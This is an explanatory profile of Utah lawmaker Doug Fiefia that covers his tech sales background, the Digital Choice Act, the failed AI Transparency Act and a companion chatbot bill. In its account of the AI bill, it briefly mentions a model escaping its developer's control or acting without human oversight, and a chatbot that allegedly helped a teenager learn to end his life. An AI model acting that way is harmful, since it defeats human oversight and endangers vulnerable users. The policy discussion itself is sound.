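# Doug Fiefia: from Google sales to the Utah Legislature

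## Education, technology sales and what he says he saw at Google

Doug Fiefia is an American politician and former technology salesman from Herriman, a suburb southwest of Salt Lake City. As of December 2026, he is a Republican member of the Utah House of Representatives for District 48 and senator-elect for Senate District 18. He was elected to the House in 2024, took office in January 2025, and moves to the Senate in January 2027. Samoa News' *First Tongan-American elected to a state senate calls for new leadership* (2026) gave his age as 37. He also co-chairs the National Task Force on State AI Policy with Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative from Vermont. The task force belongs to Future Caucus, a nonprofit network of younger lawmakers.

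Fiefia is best known for two bills. HB 418 of 2025, the Digital Choice Act, became law and lets people take their social media data from one service to another. HB 286 of 2026, the AI Transparency Act, would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, but it failed in the state Senate after the White House objected. He usually cites his years at Google when explaining why he took up these subjects.

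### A part-time legislature

Utah's Legislature has a 75-member House and a 29-member Senate. Ballotpedia's *Doug Fiefia* counts 61 Republicans and 14 Democrats in the House he joined, so bills that fail there usually lack enough Republican support. The Legislature holds one short general session a year. According to Nally (2026) in *Utah built a shield against AI harm*, the 2026 session ran from January 20 to March 6.

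A bill starts in its sponsor's chamber. A standing committee hears testimony and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber, which then debates it and votes. If it passes, the second chamber follows much the same process. Once both have agreed on a text, the governor can sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned. If the session ends before a bill passes, its sponsor has to introduce a new one the next year. A bill can pass one chamber by a big margin and still fail in the other. In 2026 a chatbot safety bill, HB 438, passed the House 68–1 but, Nally wrote, fell three votes short in the Senate.

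Congress can also undo a state's work through preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.

Utah legislators serve part-time, and most keep another job. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project's *How Utah lawmakers disclose–or don't disclose– conflicts of interest* found that 40% of House members and 51% of senators had some involvement in real estate, and it argued that members' day jobs shape how they legislate, for better and worse. It is therefore not unusual for a Utah lawmaker to draw on his trade, which in Fiefia's case is technology sales.

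### Student politics, business school and sales

Fiefia's parents came to the United States from Tonga in the 1970s, and he grew up in South Jordan, near Herriman. He led Bingham High School's football team to its first state championship in more than 60 years, according to Future Caucus' biography, *Representative Doug Fiefia (R-UT)*. The biography covers most of his career but gives no dates for his jobs or degrees.

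Utah State University's alumni profile *Man of Action* (2020) says Fiefia earned two bachelor's degrees there in 2015, in business administration and in marketing. Students elected him student body president two years in a row. He was also president of the Utah Student Association, which represents students at all of the state's colleges and universities. The Utah Statesman's *Utah State University alumnus Doug Fiefia's journey to becoming a politician* says he served two terms in the statewide post. The university and Future Caucus both say the two terms were as student body president, which is probably correct.

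Fiefia first went to the Legislature as a student officer. He told The Utah Statesman by email that his interest in politics began at the university, when he lobbied at the Capitol for buildings and programs and heard a student-backed resolution read on the floors of both chambers. "Those experiences taught me how the process really works," he wrote. The article credits student government and football with shaping him as a politician and does not mention Google. His interest in politics therefore predates his technology career, though that career could still explain what he chose to legislate about.

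After college he went into corporate sales at Workday, a business software company. He then moved to Houston for an MBA at Rice University, where his classmates made him president of the business school's student association. He finished the degree in 2020. According to Utah State University, Google then recruited him as a manager in its Google Customer Solutions unit. Around the same time he and his father started SOJO Construction, which finishes basements and does remodeling. Ballotpedia lists him as the company's owner and gives his profession as "small business owner."

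The university reported that he was working at Google in October 2020, and he was a legislator by January 2025. He later left Google, but neither Future Caucus nor the news stories in which he talks about the company give a year. Pitts (2025), in *A Utah representative's bold move to rein in Big Tech*, put his time in the industry at nearly a decade. That roughly fits the period from his graduation in 2015 to his election in 2024, though he also attended business school during those years.

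His rank at Google is also a little uncertain. The Associated Press' *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026) describes a salesperson in Silicon Valley who rose to manage a team, but according to the university's alumni profile, Google hired him as a manager. He may have moved from one management job to a bigger one, or worked at Google earlier, in a period the profile omits. One of the accounts may also be imprecise.

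The Associated Press reported in April 2026 that Fiefia works for a Utah-based cloud computing and AI company, but did not name it. Three months earlier, TechBuzz News (2026) had identified his employer as Domo, a Utah software firm, and given his title as Head of Partnerships. The two descriptions are compatible, but the name and title come only from TechBuzz News. His conflict-of-interest disclosure should show whether they are correct, because state law, in the 2022 text published by the Utah Legislature, requires legislators to name their current employers and those of the previous year, with a short description of the work. His employer matters because he writes rules for AI and appears to draw his salary from a company that sells it.

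### What "former Google employee" covers

News stories tend to describe Fiefia simply as a former Google employee, as do Samoa News and Tomco (2026), in *Deadly AI relationships with children*. Future Caucus used the same label when it announced the AI task force in July 2025, adding that he brings "real-world tech experience to the table", as Beal-Cvetko (2025) reported in *Utah lawmaker to lead national task force on AI policy*. The label is true, but it could equally describe an engineer who trains AI models or a manager who sells advertising. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) more precisely calls him a former technology sales manager.

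The Associated Press counts Fiefia in a loose network of tech workers turned state legislators, alongside Alex Bores, the Democrat who wrote New York's AI safety law. Bores was a data scientist at Palantir, a data analysis company, but Fiefia's biographies list no engineering or research work, and all three of his degrees are in business subjects.

The unit that hired him in 2020 sells advertising. Google's *Selin Song*, a page about the unit's president, says that it helps millions of small and medium businesses grow with the company's "AI-first advertising solutions". Google's *John Nicoletti*, about its head for the Americas, likewise describes work with companies on digital advertising. Neither page describes Fiefia's own duties, but a manager there would have had a close view of how Google makes money, including what advertisers pay for and why information about users makes an ad worth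 more. This knowledge is behind the Digital Choice Act, which starts from the premise that services profit by holding on to people's data, and his career gives him real standing on that point.

Sales work can also teach a person how customers use AI. Someone who helps companies adopt a model learns what they want from it, where it falls short for them, and how hard his own employer is pushing it. Fiefia's claim to this kind of experience depends on the Associated Press account of his last years at Google, and perhaps on his current job.

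Nothing in Fiefia's published career involves how developers build AI models and test them for dangerous behavior, which was the focus of the AI Transparency Act. According to the bill's summary in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), developers would have to publish safety and child protection plans, along with summaries of their risk assessments. TechBuzz News reported that Secure AI Project, a San Francisco advocacy group, "helped shape the legislation".

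In Pluribus News' *Q&A* in October 2025, Fiefia said that Utah had preferred to regulate "the deployers versus the developers", meaning the businesses that use AI rather than those that build it. Three months later he introduced a bill that imposed duties on developers. He had previously legislated on a business he had worked in, but he had at most worked near AI development. Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, objected to the bill's focus on developers and told Tomco that the state should keep a "super light touch" on how the technology develops.

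Few legislators have done the work they regulate, and writing a law that requires companies to publish their safety plans takes less technical knowledge than writing one that dictates how to test a model. The sponsor of a disclosure law most needs to understand why a company might cut corners or keep quiet, and a sales manager with revenue targets may understand that better than an engineer does. The sponsor also needs to persuade colleagues. *He once worked for Big Tech* (Beal-Cvetko, 2025) reports that Fiefia won support for the Digital Choice Act by explaining online data collection to older or less tech-savvy members. Fiefia says some of them answered that they did not follow every technical piece but agreed with the principle.

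Priestley told Pluribus News that the task force "generally has a highly technical background". That may be true of the group of 12, but it is a stretch for Fiefia, its Utah co-chair. Fiefia himself has made a smaller claim, which his résumé supports. *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol* (Cabrera, 2026) reported that after his Senate win in November 2026, he said only that his career gives him firsthand knowledge of how digital platforms operate.

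### Two accounts of disillusionment

Fiefia has explained his turn against the industry in two ways, about a year apart.

The first account is about data. Fiefia gave an early version of it in February 2025, when he presented the Digital Choice Act to a House committee. He testified that large technology companies collect enormous amounts of information to keep people hooked and then sell it to advertisers. "I quickly realized that we are not the customer. We are the product," he said, in testimony that Pitts quotes.

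He told the story more fully to KSL, a Salt Lake City news outlet, that May. He said that when he started in sales at Google, he and many colleagues saw user data as a way to connect companies with the people who were searching for them. He said he then grew uneasy about how much the company knew and what it did with that knowledge. He said the features it was building were "exploiting you and I" and users were "being served up on a silver platter". His unease eventually led him to leave, he said.

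In April 2026, when Fiefia was running for the Senate with AI regulation at the center of his campaign, the Associated Press reported that he had managed a team at Google "working with companies on the implementation of Google's early AI model" and that what he saw there disturbed him. He said that "Big Tech cares about their bottom line" and is not "doing right for the human race".

The two accounts are compatible. In both, he complains that Google put profit ahead of people, and he uses the phrase "bottom line." The simplest reading is that they describe different stages of one job, advertising first and AI later, but they may describe the same stage. Google now sells its advertising tools as AI products, so a team that helped businesses adopt "AI" could have been part of the advertising unit that hired him. The Associated Press does not say which model it meant or when he ran the team.

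Still, the AI account came late. In a May 2025 KSL interview, Fiefia discussed AI at some length, warning against repeating the mistakes of social media and criticizing a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI rules. The article doesn't mention that he had once led a team putting Google's AI into companies' hands, although the discussion gave him an obvious opportunity to bring it up. Nor does his October 2025 interview with Pluribus News, which was entirely about AI policy but was edited for length. He gave the data account while promoting his data bill and the AI account during his AI campaign. Politicians often choose the part of their past that suits the occasion, so the timing doesn't show that he invented either account. But the data account has better support, because he gave it in public testimony and again in a long interview, and it fits what is known of the unit he joined. The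 AI team appears only in one news story, in the reporter's paraphrase.

Fiefia told KSL that he realized "very quickly" that users were the product. But the university's October 2020 profile, written soon after he joined Google, says that he enjoyed the role. This is weak evidence that his unease began after the first few months, since he would have been unlikely to share doubts about a new employer in an alumni magazine.

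Fiefia is the only source for both accounts. He has not publicly named a feature, meeting or decision that changed his mind, and critics of advertising-funded media were using the line "we are the product" long before he worked at Google. No former colleague confirms or disputes what he says in either story. Google did not respond when Beal-Cvetko asked for comment, and the Associated Press article includes no response from the company.

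## First House term: election, committee posts and the social media data law

### The 2024 election

Fiefia won the Republican nomination at a party convention in April 2024, beating Goud Maragani by 60 delegate votes to 12, according to Ballotpedia. That left him as the only Republican in the race, so District 48 had no Republican primary, and he faced Democrat Stephen Middleton in the general election. Fiefia won by 13,054 votes to 7,405, or 63.8% to 36.2%, according to Salt Lake County's *Final Official Election Results* (2024). Other suburban Republicans in the county did about as well against Democrats. Jordan Teuscher won 61.0% in District 44, and Candice Pierucci won 69.0% in District 49.

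Little of the race's coverage concerned technology. The Salt Lake Tribune sent both candidates eight questions for *Democrat in Utah House District 48 election supports incentives to reduce water* (2024), covering energy, water, housing, abortion, taxes and ballot initiatives. None concerned technology, and Fiefia answered none of them. He also skipped Ballotpedia's candidate survey. Beal-Cvetko reported the following May that his campaign website described him as anti-abortion, pro-business and pro-gun. Just after the vote, he told Vandenack for *Minority hopefuls on cusp of winning* (2024), an article about minority candidates, that his understanding of Utah's Polynesian community would help him review bills.

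According to Ballotpedia's *Stephen Middleton*, Fiefia's Democratic opponent had worked as a product manager, a common job in the software industry, so Fiefia's career did not obviously set him apart either.

The social media bill looks like a project Fiefia brought with him to the Legislature. He had it ready by February 5, 2025, five weeks after taking office, and Beal-Cvetko reports that he had been thinking about the issue for years. He may have talked about data and Google to the delegates who nominated him, but nothing suggests that the wider electorate elected him to regulate social media.

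### Committee posts and bills

The early 2025 roster of the Utah House of Representatives lists Fiefia on two standing committees. Economic Development and Workforce Services reviews bills on business growth and employment, and Government Operations reviews bills on elections and the running of state agencies. None of his assignments put him in charge of technology policy, and he did not sit on the Public Utilities, Energy, and Technology Committee or on Business, Labor and Commerce.

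Speaker Mike Schultz made Fiefia vice chair of the Social Services Appropriations Subcommittee, his only leadership post, for the 2025–2026 term, according to Utah Policy's *Speaker Mike Schultz announces committee assignments for 2025-2026 term*. Appropriations subcommittees review agency budgets and recommend spending. On the Davis GOP website, Ray Ward, the subcommittee's House chair, describes his job as overseeing Utah's health and welfare programs.

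By June 2025 Fiefia had also joined Utah's Cybersecurity Commission, according to an interview with him on KSL NewsRadio's *Inside Sources* (2025). The commission advises state leaders on threats to computer systems and infrastructure, while Fiefia's bills deal with how companies treat their users.

Fiefia's seat on the economic development committee mattered most for his own bill. The committee heard the Digital Choice Act in 2025 and its follow-up in 2026, so he had a vote on both at the committee stage. His cosponsors in 2025 included Paul Cutler, the committee's vice chair, and Teuscher, who chaired the House Rules Committee. Because Fiefia was a newcomer, their support probably helped the bill more than any of his own posts did.

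Fiefia introduced three bills in 2025, compared with a chamber average of 8.0, and two passed, according to the Guide to the Utah Legislature, a website of voting statistics. Besides the Digital Choice Act, he sponsored two bills that fit his social services and government operations posts. HB 302, on federal benefits for children in state custody, became law, and HB 445, on elections, passed the House 57–14 but then died, according to Ballotpedia's bill list, which comes from the tracking service BillTrack50. On votes that split the parties, he sided with most Republicans 95% of the time, against an average of 88%, so his willingness to regulate technology companies did not reflect a wider break with his party.

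### Passing the Digital Choice Act

FastDemocracy's *Data Sharing Amendments* shows that the House committee approved the Act on February 13, 2025, and that the full House passed it 64–1 eight days later. The Senate amended it on the floor on March 5 and passed it 20–5. The House accepted the change 73–0 the same day, and Governor Spencer Cox signed the bill on March 27.

Cox named Fiefia's bill when a reporter asked for lawmakers' biggest win of the session. At a ceremonial signing in April, he said he had never seen a first-year lawmaker carry a bigger bill, Beal-Cvetko reports. Project Liberty's *Why Utah's Digital Choice Act Will Reshape Social Media in America* quotes him as saying it may be "the most important thing we've done for a generation". Because Cox was already one of the country's more vocal governors on regulating technology companies, and spoke before the main provisions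 had taken effect, his praise is better evidence of how well the bill suited his agenda than of what it will achieve.

### What the Act requires

The enrolled text of the Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2025) covers public websites and apps where account holders create profiles, interact with each other and post most of the content. It protects users located in Utah. The definition sets no minimum number of users or amount of revenue, so the interoperability duties apply to start-ups as well as to Facebook. It excludes email, cloud storage and document-sharing services, as well as services run by religious organizations that are exempt from property tax.

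These exclusions weaken the idea that the law responds to what Fiefia saw at Google. The law exempts Gmail, Google Drive and Google Docs, and it does not cover search engines because they are not social media services. It probably covers YouTube, but it mainly affects companies that compete with Google for advertising. Companies also do not have to hand over the inferences they have drawn about a user, which account for much of the value of targeted advertising.

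Utah's 2022 consumer privacy law already let people delete data they had given a company, although Beal-Cvetko and Project Liberty both credit Fiefia's Act with this. The 2022 law also let people get a copy of that data and opt out of targeted advertising. Fiefia's Act added a right to request corrections and made two larger changes for social media.

One is data portability. A service that receives a request for a copy of a user's data must now include the social graph, a record of whom the user is connected to and interacts with. Under the 2025 text, this covers the user's connections, posts, comments and reactions, other people's responses to the user's posts, and the metadata attached to these. It excludes anything other users have marked private, including their private messages. The copy must be portable where "technically feasible" and readily usable where "practicable", which gives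 companies some room to dispute how far they must comply.

The other is interoperability, which requires a lasting connection between services. Each company must build an interface through which users can share a common set of their data with other services they choose. Users can also let outside services read their posts and receive notice of new ones. The interface must use an open protocol, a public technical standard free of license fees and patent restrictions, and must allow different services to "access, contribute to, and synchronize" a user's data. The company must offer reasonable terms that do not favor one service over another, though it may charge a reasonable fee for heavy use. It must also give rivals an equivalent of any interface it has built between its own social networks, as Meta might between Facebook and Instagram.

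Under the Act, Utah's Division of Consumer Protection may identify suitable protocols, but the Act does not choose one itself. If a company uses a protocol the Division has identified, its terms are legally presumed to be fair, though the state can try to rebut that presumption.

The division also enforces the law. It can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation or take it to court, where a judge can impose a civil penalty of the same size, award damages and make the company give up money it earned by breaking the law. Defying an order costs up to $5,000 per violation. The Act does not specify how to count violations. The fine is trivial for a large company if one faulty interface is one violation, but it could be enormous if every affected user counts separately. Enforcement is thin for a law that asks officials to judge technical standards and access terms, because the division must work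 within its existing budget and the Act gives users no right to sue.

### One user's move

A woman in Riverton with ten years of posts on a large social network might want to try a small rival. If she asks the large network for her data, it has to send her a file with her posts, her list of connections, the comments she left for others and the public replies her friends left for her. If the rival can read the file, she can upload it and have her history there, which is what portability offers. But her friends are still on the old network, and her list of connections does not let them see what she posts on the new one.

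Interoperability is meant to close that gap. Once she consents and picks the rival as a service to share with, the two services exchange her data through the open protocol, and what she posts on the old network appears on the rival without another download. The words "contribute to, and synchronize" suggest that data should also flow the other way. If it does, she can give up the old app without losing her audience, because her friends there can still read what she posts from the rival, much as a Gmail user can write to someone on Outlook.

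### Is a social graph property?

Fiefia defends the law to fellow conservatives as a matter of ownership. He told Beal-Cvetko that what he posts on a platform is "actually my property", then said, "I created this. I wrote that. I posted this." He argues that users own what they create, so a platform must let them take it. On this argument the law protects property, and a Republican who believes in free markets can vote for it.

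The argument is strongest for a user's own posts. Under copyright law, people who write posts or take photographs generally own them and license them to the platform. The argument is harder to apply to the social graph, because it is unclear whether anyone owns the fact that two people know each other, a reply has its own author, and the service generates much of the metadata.

Even if a user clearly owns something, a company does not necessarily have to hand it over. Someone who writes a letter keeps the copyright, but the recipient owns the paper and does not have to send back a copy. Fiefia needs another reason why a company should have to release the data it holds.

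Fiefia told colleagues that his bill resembled the rules under the Telecommunications Act of 1996 that let customers keep their telephone numbers when they change carriers. Customers do not own those numbers, which American regulators treat as a public resource. Carriers have to release them because many people would otherwise stay with a bad carrier to avoid getting a new number. The same argument about competition would support Fiefia's bill even if nobody owned a social graph.

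Supporters outside the Legislature mostly made the same argument. Ravi Iyer, a social psychologist at the University of Southern California, told Pitts that platforms have grown despite "many people disliking their products" because of network effects, meaning that people stay where everyone else is. Harvard's Ash Center likewise describes platforms as "walled gardens" that make leaving difficult. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Ancestry.com, said his company's family app on Facebook had 120 million users when Facebook shut it out, which cost the company $750,000 a month in revenue and led to 40 layoffs. Allen has an obvious grievance, and his story is more about Facebook's power over another business than its hold on users, but it shows why a start-up would not want to depend on access that a platform can withdraw.

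Moving a phone number doesn't transfer anyone else's information, but moving social media data can. Telephone networks also already connect with each other, so friends on any carrier can still call. Someone who moves only their profile to a new social network can't reach people on the old one. The telephone comparison therefore explains portability but not the need for interoperability.

If a friend left a public comment under one of the Riverton woman's photographs, Fiefia's reasoning would make the comment the friend's property. The 2025 text nonetheless includes it in the woman's copy unless the friend had marked it private. The Act thus gave one user control over something that its sponsor's reasoning treats as another's property. The woman's copy also includes the friend's name, as part of her list of connections, but not private messages the friend sent her.

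### Privacy, security, cost and the 2026 rewrite

This is also the main privacy objection to the law. Facebook once let outside apps collect information about their users' friends, and Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data that one such app had gathered on tens of millions of people. The 2025 text requires a user's consent before data passes through an interface, but it does not specify whether a friend must also consent.

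The security worry is that every connected service becomes another place where data can leak. The Act requires social media companies to "reasonably secure" the data they obtain through an interface, but does not define the term. Other outside services that receive the data only have to follow their own privacy notices and security practices in protecting it, and these could be weak.

The cost of complying is a problem mostly for smaller services. A large company can afford engineers to build an interface and keep its documentation current, while a start-up has the same duties and less money. Allen told Pitts that the bill would give small start-ups "a fighting chance" against large companies. That could be worth the cost for a start-up trying to draw people away from Facebook, but a small hobby network with no such ambition would mostly see the expense.

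Fiefia returned to the law with HB 408, the Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026). On March 3, Senator John D. Johnson proposed a substitute, published by the Utah Legislature, that would have made the bill repeal the entire Digital Choice Act. The Senate rejected a substitute on March 5, according to the action log in BillSponsor's *Utah House Bill 408*. The log does not name the substitute's author, but the timing and numbering suggest it was Johnson's. The Senate then adopted and passed a version from Wayne Harper, a Republican, and the House agreed to it that same day, one day before the session ended.

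In the state code, the Act's original text takes effect on July 1, 2026, and the text amended by HB 408 replaces it on July 1, 2027 (Utah Legislature, *Utah Digital Choice Act*, 2025). HB 408 did not postpone the Act, so the original rules apply to companies now.

| | In effect since July 1, 2026 | From July 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Friends' replies to a user's posts | Part of the user's social graph | Removed from it |
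| Consent for sharing through an interface | From "the user" | Also from friends whose data would go along |
| How much a user shares | A common set of data | All of that set, or a part the user selects |
| Time to supply a copy | No deadline in the Act | Five business days |
| Technical failures | No special protection | No violation if the company tried in good faith to prevent and fix an outage |
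| Rivals' access to a company's internal interfaces | An equivalent version | No longer required |
| Data arriving from other services | No explicit exemption | No duty to accept it |

The consent rule fixes the problem with the friend's comment and brings the law closer to Fiefia's principle that people control what they create. It also makes leaving a service harder, because many people ignore requests for consent, and the data that moves to the new service won't include friends who do.

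The last row matters more because, under the amended text, a network has to let data out but can refuse to let any in. Email works across providers because each one accepts messages from the others. From July 2027 the Riverton woman could still follow her friends' posts from the rival service, provided they are in Utah and give permission, but the large network would not have to show her posts to them.

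## AI safety plans, White House opposition and the case for state authority

Fiefia argues for regulating AI early because he thinks governments waited too long to write rules for social media. "AI is already shaping kids' lives and the rules just haven't caught up," he said in a January 2026 interview quoted in *Deadly AI relationships with children*. He also wants the technology to succeed. He presented his AI bills as the "next step" for a state that had become a model for accelerating AI safely, and he later said he hoped for rules that let AI "flourish" while protecting children. He has been more specific about the dangers, which he sees as ranging from chatbots that harm teenagers to catastrophes that cross state lines.

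Lawmakers who regulate a technology early have to guess which harms will matter. The Digital Choice Act came two decades after Facebook, and Fiefia still had to rewrite parts of it within a year. AI changes faster, so it makes sense to start by having companies report what they find, which gives legislators evidence to use later. Fiefia proposed roughly this in HB 286, the AI Transparency Act.

### What the AI Transparency Act would have required

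The version that reached the House floor, published by the Utah Legislature, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had at least $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller frontier developers mainly have to avoid making misleading statements about the risks or punishing whistleblowers.

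The bill requires large developers to publish a safety plan for catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model might do this by helping someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. The plan has to explain how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, what it does in that case, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

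If the company also runs a chatbot that has at least 1 million monthly users and is likely to attract minors, it needs a child protection plan. The bill defines a child safety incident as chatbot behavior toward a minor that, if a human did it, would legally count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress.

The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so the company would probably worry more about bad publicity.

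### A large developer and a start-up

Before putting a new model into, for example, a chatbot used by millions of people, many of them teenagers, a large developer has to publish summaries of its risk assessments, including the results and how far outsiders took part. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies what it removed. Every three months, it also has to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

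If a company discovered that its chatbot had coached a 15-year-old in self-harm, it would have 15 days to report this to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. It would have 24 hours to tell the police or another public safety agency if it discovered a critical incident that put lives at imminent risk, such as a model out of its control.

An engineer then notices that the company skipped outside testing promised in its plan, and writes to the state office. The company cannot legally fire or demote the engineer for writing. If it does, the engineer can sue for reinstatement, double back pay and damages.

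Suppose a start-up in Lehi pays for access to the same model and builds a homework tutor on it. The start-up has not trained a model near the threshold, so the bill imposes no requirements on it, even if 2 million children sign up. The large developer's child protection plan does not have to cover the tutor either, because the bill counts only chatbots that the developer operates. The thresholds spare Utah's start-ups the cost of compliance but leave the tutor's users without the bill's protection.

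### Disclosure or control of development?

Fiefia told the House committee that his bill would not touch development or micromanage algorithms (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). He said companies would have to "just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe", explain how they would keep the public safe, and report any incidents.

The bill requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety plans, so the state could penalize a company for not following its own plans. The plans also have to cover decisions made before the public sees a model, including whether to release it and whether to use it extensively inside the company.

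But the company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and it needs no permission to train or release a model. It can also change its plan, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Fiefia was right that the bill does not regulate algorithms, but he understated how much it affects development, because managing a model's risks is part of developing it.

His argument on the House floor depended on the duty to comply. According to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*, he told members about a teenager named Adam who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. He said the company had rushed the product out to beat a competitor and "didn't follow their own safety protocols." If so, requiring the company to publish those protocols would not have been enough, because the state would also have needed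 a way to make the company follow them.

### How the bill died

Fiefia presented the bill on January 27, 2026, to the economic development committee, on which he sat. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) list Scott Wisor and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt as helping him. Wisor was policy director of Secure AI Project, the advocacy group that helped shape the bill. Seven people then spoke in favor, most of them from groups concerned with children and technology. The Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, and TechNet, an industry association, spoke against. The committee approved the bill 8–0, with two members absent.

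The hearing made the bill look mainly like a child safety measure, although much of its text concerns catastrophic risk. That emphasis helped the bill politically in Utah. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* (2026) reported that 90% of Utah voters supported the bill, but it is a sponsor's announcement and therefore a weak source for a poll result.

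The bill came up on the House floor on February 5. Casey Snider, the House majority leader, moved to circle it, which sets a bill aside without a final vote. On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), that the administration was "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda."

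The dates in the Utah Legislature's bill history rule out UPR's account, which places the memo a few days before Snider's motion. The White House may still have influenced the motion. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on February 15 that officials had spoken with Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks, urging him to drop the bill. Those conversations could have begun before February 5. A source told Axios that the officials had offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable.

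The House never took the bill up again. On March 3 it went back to the House Rules Committee, and on March 6, the last day of the session, the House struck its enacting clause and filed it with the bills that had not passed. Trackers from Better Utah, an advocacy group, and BillTrack50 (2026) show the same sequence. The bill therefore died in the House, not in the Senate as the Associated Press and Broadband Breakfast reported. The mistake is easy to make because the memo was addressed to the Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, and Fiefia's other AI bill did die in the Senate. Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia withdrew the bill, but the bill's history lists no withdrawal.

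### The objections and his replies

Dan McCay, the Republican state senator whom Fiefia later challenged for his seat, objected that the bill would drive AI business out of Utah. Cabrera wrote that other Republican leaders feared rules on development would push companies to move to countries with laxer laws.

The bill is not limited to companies based in Utah, so a developer could not escape it by closing a Utah office. It also exempts nearly every start-up. McCay's objection is more plausible as a worry about reputation, since investors who don't check which companies a bill covers may avoid a state that seems eager to regulate. Fiefia's side argued that the bill required little new, because most AI companies had already volunteered to write safety plans.

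House Speaker Mike Schultz raised national security, telling reporters he could understand the administration's concern about states "telling the federal government around what to do". The bill puts no duties on the federal government, excludes its lawful activities and lets companies redact material for national security reasons. Schultz still has a point, because the federal government usually handles weapons and cyberattacks, and a state AI office has little experience with either.

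The administration's main argument is for a single national standard. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reported that it complains of a "patchwork" of state laws. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate. Developers generally sell the same model across the country, so each state that adds its own rules raises their costs.

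This is a good argument against fifty different laws, but a weaker one against Fiefia's bill. Axios noted that the bill resembled California's AI transparency law, so a company already complying there would have had less to do in Utah. The bill also allowed the state office to create alternative procedures if the federal government adopted equivalent or stricter reporting rules. The memo addressed neither point. Fiefia told NPR that the White House had "basically mentioned" its opposition. In his statement to Axios, he thanked the White House for its engagement and said he hoped to find common ground.

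### The companion chatbot bill

Fiefia's HB 438, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, regulated companies that operate chatbots simulating friendship or romance, whether or not those companies had trained the underlying model. This was closer to Utah's usual practice of regulating those who use AI. Cullimore, who had objected to rules for developers, sponsored the bill in the Senate. Schultz said the House would "for sure" go ahead with it.

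As Cabrera described the bill when it left the House, it required companion chatbots to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human. The chatbots could not produce content for minors that promoted suicide, self-harm, illegal activity or sexual behavior, and they had to offer crisis resources to users who expressed suicidal thoughts. Fiefia told the House that 72% of teenagers had tried such chatbots, citing a report by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media.

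The House passed the bill almost unanimously on February 20. By the Senate vote on March 5, the bill called for the reminders every three hours, according to Better Utah's summary. The final version would also have given parents tools to set time limits or disable access, switched off targeted advertising to minors by default, and protected operators from some liability if they used state-approved age checks. PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) lists three new substitutes dated March 5. The Senate rejected the bill 12–15.

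The White House memo was only about HB 286, and the administration's framework allows some state laws protecting children, so federal opposition does not obviously explain this defeat. The bill may have lost votes because of late changes, or senators may have disliked the policy itself.

### The fight over preemption

Fiefia had opposed federal preemption before the White House came out against his bill. In 2025 he wrote a letter against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the U.S. Senate then removed from a budget bill by a vote of 99 to 1. Late that year President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

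The Great American AI Act, a draft that appeared in Congress in June 2026, would have frozen state AI laws for three years. Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the freeze on June 16, Broadband Breakfast reported. They warned that technology companies would "weaponize such a provision in court" to strike down state laws. Some people who liked the rest of the draft also objected to the freeze. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

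Fiefia made his case on December 1 at a Washington panel that Keith covered. He called states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He said of a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

States can move fast. Utah's committee approved HB 286 a week after its introduction, and UPR credits the state with the first law aimed specifically at generative AI, in 2024. But Utah has only one short session a year, so a bill that fails in March usually waits ten months, until January, which is a long time if three years is a lifetime in AI. Moving fast can also produce contradictory laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the panel that some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it.

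Fiefia wants states to coordinate to address complaints about a patchwork of state laws, which is the purpose of the Future Caucus task force he leads with Monique Priestley. He acknowledged the concern in October 2025 but said "that's why we're coming together." Sharing ideas could make state laws more alike, but the task force's 12 legislators cannot bind even their own states.

Fiefia also argues that states have to act because Congress has not. Congress still has no comprehensive AI law, but his argument weakened somewhat on July 23, 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The act uses the same 10^26 threshold as Fiefia's bill and goes further on catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, it would require annual independent audits of large developers, let the Commerce Secretary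 suspend a dangerous model, and allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only its introduction and referral to committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

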